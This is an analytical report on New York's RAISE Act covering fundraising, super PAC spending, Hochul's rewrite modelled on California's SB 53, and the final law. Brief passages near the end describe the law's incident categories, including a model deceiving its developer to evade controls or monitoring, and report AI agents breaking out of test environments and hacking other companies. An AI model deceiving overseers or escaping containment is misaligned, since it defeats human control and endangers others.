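The parents' letter to Hochul overstated the bill, as some of the industry's letters had. It said a company would have to hold back a model that encouraged minors to harm themselves. The passed bill banned releasing a model only if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so the ban would not have covered a chatbot that drove one teenager to suicide. The parents had a strong case for regulating chatbots, but much of it concerned harms outside this bill.

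### Fundraisers for Hochul

While the bill awaited Hochul's decision, its supporters and opponents both helped her raise money for her 2026 re-election campaign. On 3 October 2025, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant, with AI experts and software engineers among the guests. It raised nearly $250,000, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by San Francisco Public Press.

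A later *Times* story described a trip Hochul made to San Francisco, where the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC's president, Julie Samuels, helped her raise donations. Dayen reported that Conway had opposed the bill for months and that he and Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. Neither article gives a sum for the opponents' events, so the only total on record is for the fundraiser that the bill's sponsor co-hosted. San Francisco Public Press reported that Leading the Future donated to Hochul, but the fundraising it described involved Conway, one of the super PAC's backers.

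Dayen's unnamed sources suggested that Hochul had held the bill for so long to extract as much as possible from both sides, but they were guessing at her motives. New York governors often leave controversial bills until December, which could also explain the delay. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said, "Campaign donations have no impact on government decisions." Lapowsky printed that denial in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, along with an account of the rewrite Hochul was proposing.

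Outsiders can't verify Devoe's denial, but the fundraisers are weak evidence against it. Bores helped raise a quarter of a million dollars for Hochul, and she still asked him to accept a replacement for his bill. The fundraisers show at most that both sides were willing to spend money for her goodwill.

### Leading the Future and the race against Bores

The super PAC Leading the Future formed in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million to support politicians who favor light regulation of AI. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. The filings record Brockman's gift as his own, not OpenAI's. Together, the four donors supplied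 about 99% of the total. The search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. In November, Leading the Future chose him as its first target. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told Bellan that the RAISE Act exemplified "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China. Bores said he forwarded such threats to his constituents.

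An affiliated super PAC called Think Big ran the first advertisement in the second week of December. The advertisement attacked Bores for a bill that "hands AI to state regulators" and would "crush innovation", Dayen reported. The primary was more than six months away, but Hochul's decision was due within weeks. Lapowsky thought the timing suggested that the super PAC might also have been trying to influence Hochul. One person who had seen Hochul's proposed changes told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

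That person was guessing, and the dates don't fit the advertisement very well. It came out in the same week that Hochul sent her rewrite to the legislature, and her staff had presumably begun work on the text before then. The threat to spend heavily against Bores is a more plausible influence because it had been public since mid-November. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that he and Bores "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the amendments, but he was speaking for the sponsors, and his remark isn't evidence of what influenced Hochul.

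Think Big spent little before she signed the bill. It spent $118,000 against Bores in all of 2025, according to an article excerpted by LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people and organizations. The total had reached $1.1 million by mid-February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026), and $6.46 million by 9 June, according to a filing with the FEC (2026) dated 10 June. Transformer's *Think Big*, a page that tracks the group's filings, gives a final figure of $8.16 million. Conway gave Think Big $500,000, and nearly all the rest of its money came from Leading the Future.

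The filings are less informative about where the money went. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a campaign finance law group, filed a complaint alleging that Think Big and a sister super PAC were unlawfully concealing who ultimately received their payments. The 10 June filing, for example, lists a Nevada company, Lantern Production Consultants, as the payee for $267,778 of digital, cable and streaming advertising. If the complaint is right, the totals may still be accurate, but the public can't see which firms did the work.

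Bores had wealthy backers too. Public First Action, a group that Anthropic funds, entered the race through its Democratic arm in February with $450,000. Anthropic said its donation could not go toward federal elections. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, committed $3.5 million to counter the attacks. Around the start of June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* showed that AI-focused super PACs had spent $5.5 million for Bores and $4.17 million against him. Later that month, an article in *The Verge*, reposted by The Verge Today (2026), put the combined spending of the super PACs backing him at $19.4 million, more than twice what Think Big had spent to defeat him. Employees of AI companies also donated to him directly, including $186,000 from staff at Anthropic, $73,800 from staff at Google and $57,500 from staff at OpenAI.

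Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, as CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the super PAC helped to defeat the bill's author without electing an opponent of the bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin was sympathetic to Bores. The attacks also drew millions of dollars to Bores's side, so it is hard to separate the effect of the backlash from that of the money. Asked about the result, Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep backing candidates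 who support a national framework.

### Did the opponents spend "millions"?

On the day Hochul signed the bill, Gounardes and Bores said in a New York State Senate press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had "spent millions attempting to kill or water down its safety requirements". The release's subheading attributes the millions to lobbying by "Big Tech firms", but the sums on record for 2025 are much smaller.

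| Who paid | For what | Amount | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network | Lobbying contracts | Over $250,000 | State disclosures |
| American Innovators Network | Google ads on the RAISE Act | Almost $60,000 | Ad records |
| American Innovators Network | Facebook ads, partly on other bills | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | Ad records |
| AI Alliance | Ads on Meta's platforms | $17,000 to $25,000 | Meta's Ad Library |
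| Think Big | Campaign against Bores | $118,000 | Article excerpted by LittleSis |

Together these come to a little over $500,000, about twice what Bores's one fundraiser brought in for Hochul. The true total could be somewhat lower. Transformer reported that the network spent "at least $300,000", but its separate figures add up to more than $360,000. Some of the advertising money may have passed through the lobbying contracts and been counted twice.

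The table also has no figures for Alphabet's or Meta's lobbyists, the trade associations' staff, the text messages and the ads on X, or anything the network spent after early October. With those included, the total might well pass $1 million. Technology companies may have spent several million dollars on all their lobbying in New York that year, but the public figures do not show that they spent millions on the RAISE Act.

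Coverage of the fight also cites some much larger sums that were for election campaigns. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), but that money was for congressional races across the country. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs that focused mostly on candidates in California. Think Big spent millions against Bores, but more than 98% of it came after 2025, by which time Hochul had signed the bill and the sponsors had agreed to her terms.

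## How Hochul's rewrite became the final law

On Monday, 8 December 2025, Hochul asked the legislature to send her the RAISE Act, according to Route Fifty, and it did so the next day. She sent back her redline that same day. Press reports put her deadline for a decision at 19 or 20 December, which left the sponsors about ten days to save what they could of the bill.

### The redline

Hochul's office had replaced the entire bill with the text of California's SB 53, almost word for word. Lapowsky, Dayen and Axios learned this from people who had reviewed the draft. City & State, whose article Route Fifty republished, obtained the draft itself, and Bloomberg Government viewed the text for *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). Hochul's office would not discuss the details, but the accounts agree closely enough to leave little doubt about the main terms.

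The redline would apply most duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the clause on distilled models. Companies would have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum fine would be $1 million for any violation. The safety plan would become a "framework" describing a company's general approach.

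One of Lapowsky's sources said of the missing distillation clause, "They just let China off the hook." Bores had DeepSeek in mind, but a company that only distilled models would still have had to meet the bill's $100 million threshold to be covered, so removing the clause weakened the bill less than the source suggested. The revenue threshold may matter more, since it could exclude a Chinese developer that trained a very powerful model but earned little from it.

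A source also told Lapowsky that there was little difference between signing this text and vetoing the bill. That was nearly true for the largest developers, because they would have to comply with SB 53 in California anyway. A New York copy of that law would mainly have given a second attorney general the power to fine them.

According to the same sources, the redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked. In talks with lawmakers, the trade group had indicated that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, but Hochul's draft did not reflect those preferences. The sources were anonymous and unhappy with the redline, and Lapowsky's article does not specify which language the group preferred. Tech:NYC declined to comment. In public it had asked for alignment with California, which is what Hochul proposed. If the sources are right, her office either had its own reasons for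 wanting to copy California's law outright or was listening to someone else. Fox News reported that Bores blamed pressure from Big Tech.

### The stalemate and Trump's executive order

Legislative leaders would not accept a plain copy of SB 53. Three people familiar with the talks told City & State that neither side seemed willing to move and that Hochul's office had hardly discussed a compromise. They expected a veto if the redline was her final offer. One of Lapowsky's sources described Hochul's message as "Take it or leave it."

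On 11 December, two days after the redline, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Andrews explains in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the order relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. It could not repeal the laws itself. Trump had announced the order earlier that week, so Hochul's staff may have expected it when they sent the redline, but none of the accounts of the talks links the two.

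The order may have made a veto less attractive to Hochul, who was running for re-election as a Democrat. A veto that week would have stopped a state AI law just as Trump was trying to stop such laws. When she signed the bill, she wrote on X that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI and that she did.

### The agreement and the amending law

The two sides reached a deal on Friday, 19 December, and Hochul signed the bill that day. The deal kept California's text as the base. Gounardes later told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on this: "We could not get them to see our point of view on that." City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes several additions the sponsors won. They recovered the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report an incident once a company reasonably believed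 one had occurred. Safety plans would have to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" risks, rather than how it "approaches" them, as in California's law. Repeat violations would carry penalties of up to $3 million, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee the law.

In her approval memo, Hochul wrote that the passed bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). NetChoice and the AI Alliance had made much the same complaint in June. Hochul described the changes as "certain clarifications", although they replaced the bill's whole text.

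Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces more of the memo, including Hochul's statement that if an outsider had modified a model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what the developer knew. The amending bill contains no such sentence, though it lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for a harm.

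The sponsors introduced the amending bill in January 2026 as S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly. The Senate passed it that month and the Assembly on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March, which moved the law's effective date to 1 January 2027. The original law had been due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after the December signing, so the text the legislature passed in June seems to have been in force on paper for eight days, probably with no practical effect.

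### The three texts compared

In the table, bold marks the terms the sponsors won in December. The redline column is based on the press accounts, except for the harm threshold, which comes from SB 53. The last column is based on the text of S8828 published by the New York State Senate (2026).

| Provision | Passed bill | Hochul's redline | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million; lighter duties for smaller ones |
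| Safety plan | Detailed protocol, published before release, with a copy to the state | Published framework describing the developer's approach | Published framework describing **"in detail"** how the developer **"handles"** ten topics |
| Deployment ban | No release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Reportable incident | Critical harm, or a listed event showing an increased risk of it | Mostly events that have already caused harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm, but **reasonable belief** that one has occurred is enough |
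| When a report is due | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death | **72 hours**, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Distilled models | Covered if distillation cost over $5 million in computing | No special coverage | No special coverage |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then **$3 million** |
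| Harm threshold | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Overseeing office | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general; no new office reported | Attorney general, plus **a new office in the Department of Financial Services** |

The 72-hour deadline was the sponsors' most visible success, but it now applies to far fewer events. The final law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm:

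- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Lapowsky and Route Fifty both describe the California language as requiring reports only after harm has occurred, which is right for stolen weights but overlooks the deceptive model. If hackers copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft under the passed bill, provided there was demonstrable evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm. Under the final law, the developer need not report it until someone dies or is injured, by which time the weights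 may have been circulating for months. Gounardes's spokesperson told San Francisco Public Press that his office had written the earlier provision to close this loophole in California's law.

In September 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) mentioned several cases in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. The final law does not require a report of such a breakout if nobody is injured, the damage is below $1 billion and the model has not deceived its developer. The passed bill might have required one, because its list included models acting on their own.

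The final law answers Hochul's complaint about specificity in a way that suits developers. It names ten topics that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity, outside testing and the risks of using a model internally. But each company defines its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a court no longer has to decide what "reasonable" protections are. The state also lost its right to see a fuller copy of the plan, and companies no longer have to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The framework must still cover its topics "in detail", so the attorney general can seek a fine if it is too vague to comply.

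The new office can write rules, which may let it restore some of this. The law expressly allows it to consider requiring companies to submit their frameworks or publish more information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California's law gives its agency no comparable power. The office probably could not bring back the deployment ban this way, because the additional requirements the law mentions all concern reporting and disclosure.

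Copying California also made the law broader in one respect. Serious injuries to 60 people would have been below the passed bill's threshold, but they are above the final law's if they came from a single incident of a kind the law lists. Those kinds now include a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Under the final law, the attorney general can seek a fine if a large frontier developer fails to publish or report required information, makes a false statement about its risks, or doesn't follow its own framework. The law does not make developers liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems enable, although Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) describes them as liable. The bill the legislature passed also let the attorney general ask a court to order a company to stop a violation, but the final law's section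 on violations includes only fines.

### Two companies under the three texts

Under the passed bill, a laboratory with no revenue would be a large developer if it had spent $150 million on the final training run of one model, using more than 10^26 operations. It would have the full set of duties and could face a $10 million penalty for a first violation.

Under the redline, the laboratory would have escaped the main duties because it earns nothing. The final law also does not require it to write a safety framework or register. When it releases the model, it must publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no risk assessment. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. These duties have little force because the fines apply only to large frontier developers.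 The laboratory's position would change if a company with more than $500 million in revenue controlled it, because the law counts affiliates' revenue.

The passed bill would, for example, forbid a company with $2 billion in annual revenue from releasing a new model if the company's own tests showed that it would create an unreasonable risk of helping someone build a biological weapon. If the company released the model anyway, the attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and ask a court to stop the release.

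Neither the redline nor the final law forbids the release. Under the final law, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results by the time the model comes out, though it may redact details for reasons such as public safety. If the company promised in its framework not to release such a model, the release breaks the law and carries a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The redline would have capped the penalty at $1 million each time. A company that never made the promise could lawfully release the same model, and one that did could loosen its framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The final law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, although customers and the press may punish a company for a weak framework.

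### Reactions to the signing

Some former opponents were fairly content with the final law. In a statement from Tech:NYC (2025), Samuels called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and thanked Hochul. Vanessa Day, who runs the American Innovators Network, also thanked her for amendments that recognized the needs of "Little Tech", but still complained in the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* of a growing patchwork of state rules for small developers. Very few small developers train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those that do have only the lighter duties.

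Andrews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support and saw an advantage in having similar laws in two large states. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company still preferred a federal standard but called the combination of New York and California "a big step in the right direction".

The sponsors presented the outcome as a victory. Bores told City & State that they had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". New York's law is stronger than California's on deadlines, repeat fines and rulemaking, but it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from California were about a 95% match for SB 53's text and judged the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. That judgment understates what the new office could do with its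 powers, though in early 2026 nobody could know how it would use them. In January, Gounardes told the outlet that he was happy with the outcome but would return to try to fix what Hochul's office had refused.

### Preparations for 1 January 2027

The new office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. In September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company. As deputy director, he is to oversee the law's rollout. On 10 November DIGIT opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The companies that register will pay for the office. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and DIGIT's first annual summary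 of them is not due until 2028.

Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit on 17 November to lead enforcement of the act. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit will also handle other AI laws, including rules on chatbots and suicidal users. In September her office had publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, but the portal does not add the whistleblower protections against retaliation that the sponsors deleted before the vote.

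A year after cutting the bill back, Hochul was talking about going further. In September she raised the possibility of safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut down an AI system. In November she founded a state research center to test whether AI systems are safe (CBS News, *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*, 2026). Two weeks later she said AI regulation would be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 2026). She has not publicly committed to restoring the deployment ban or the wider reporting duty.

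The main threat to the law now comes from the federal government. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers think the New York and California laws could be prime targets under Trump's executive order. They expect the federal government to argue that such laws interfere with interstate commerce or compel speech, as NetChoice argued in June 2025. The RAISE Act's limit to models developed, deployed or operating in New York could help defend it against the interstate commerce argument, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). StateScoop's account of the federal dispute in mid-November 2026 mentions no lawsuit against the RAISE Act.

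Congress could do more to weaken the RAISE Act than a lawsuit could. OpenAI and the American Innovators Network both responded to the signing by asking for federal rules, which could override New York's law. In June 2026 a coalition of state legislators urged Congress to reject one such proposal, the Great American AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in November. Meanwhile, Illinois has adopted a law similar to New York's and California's, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.
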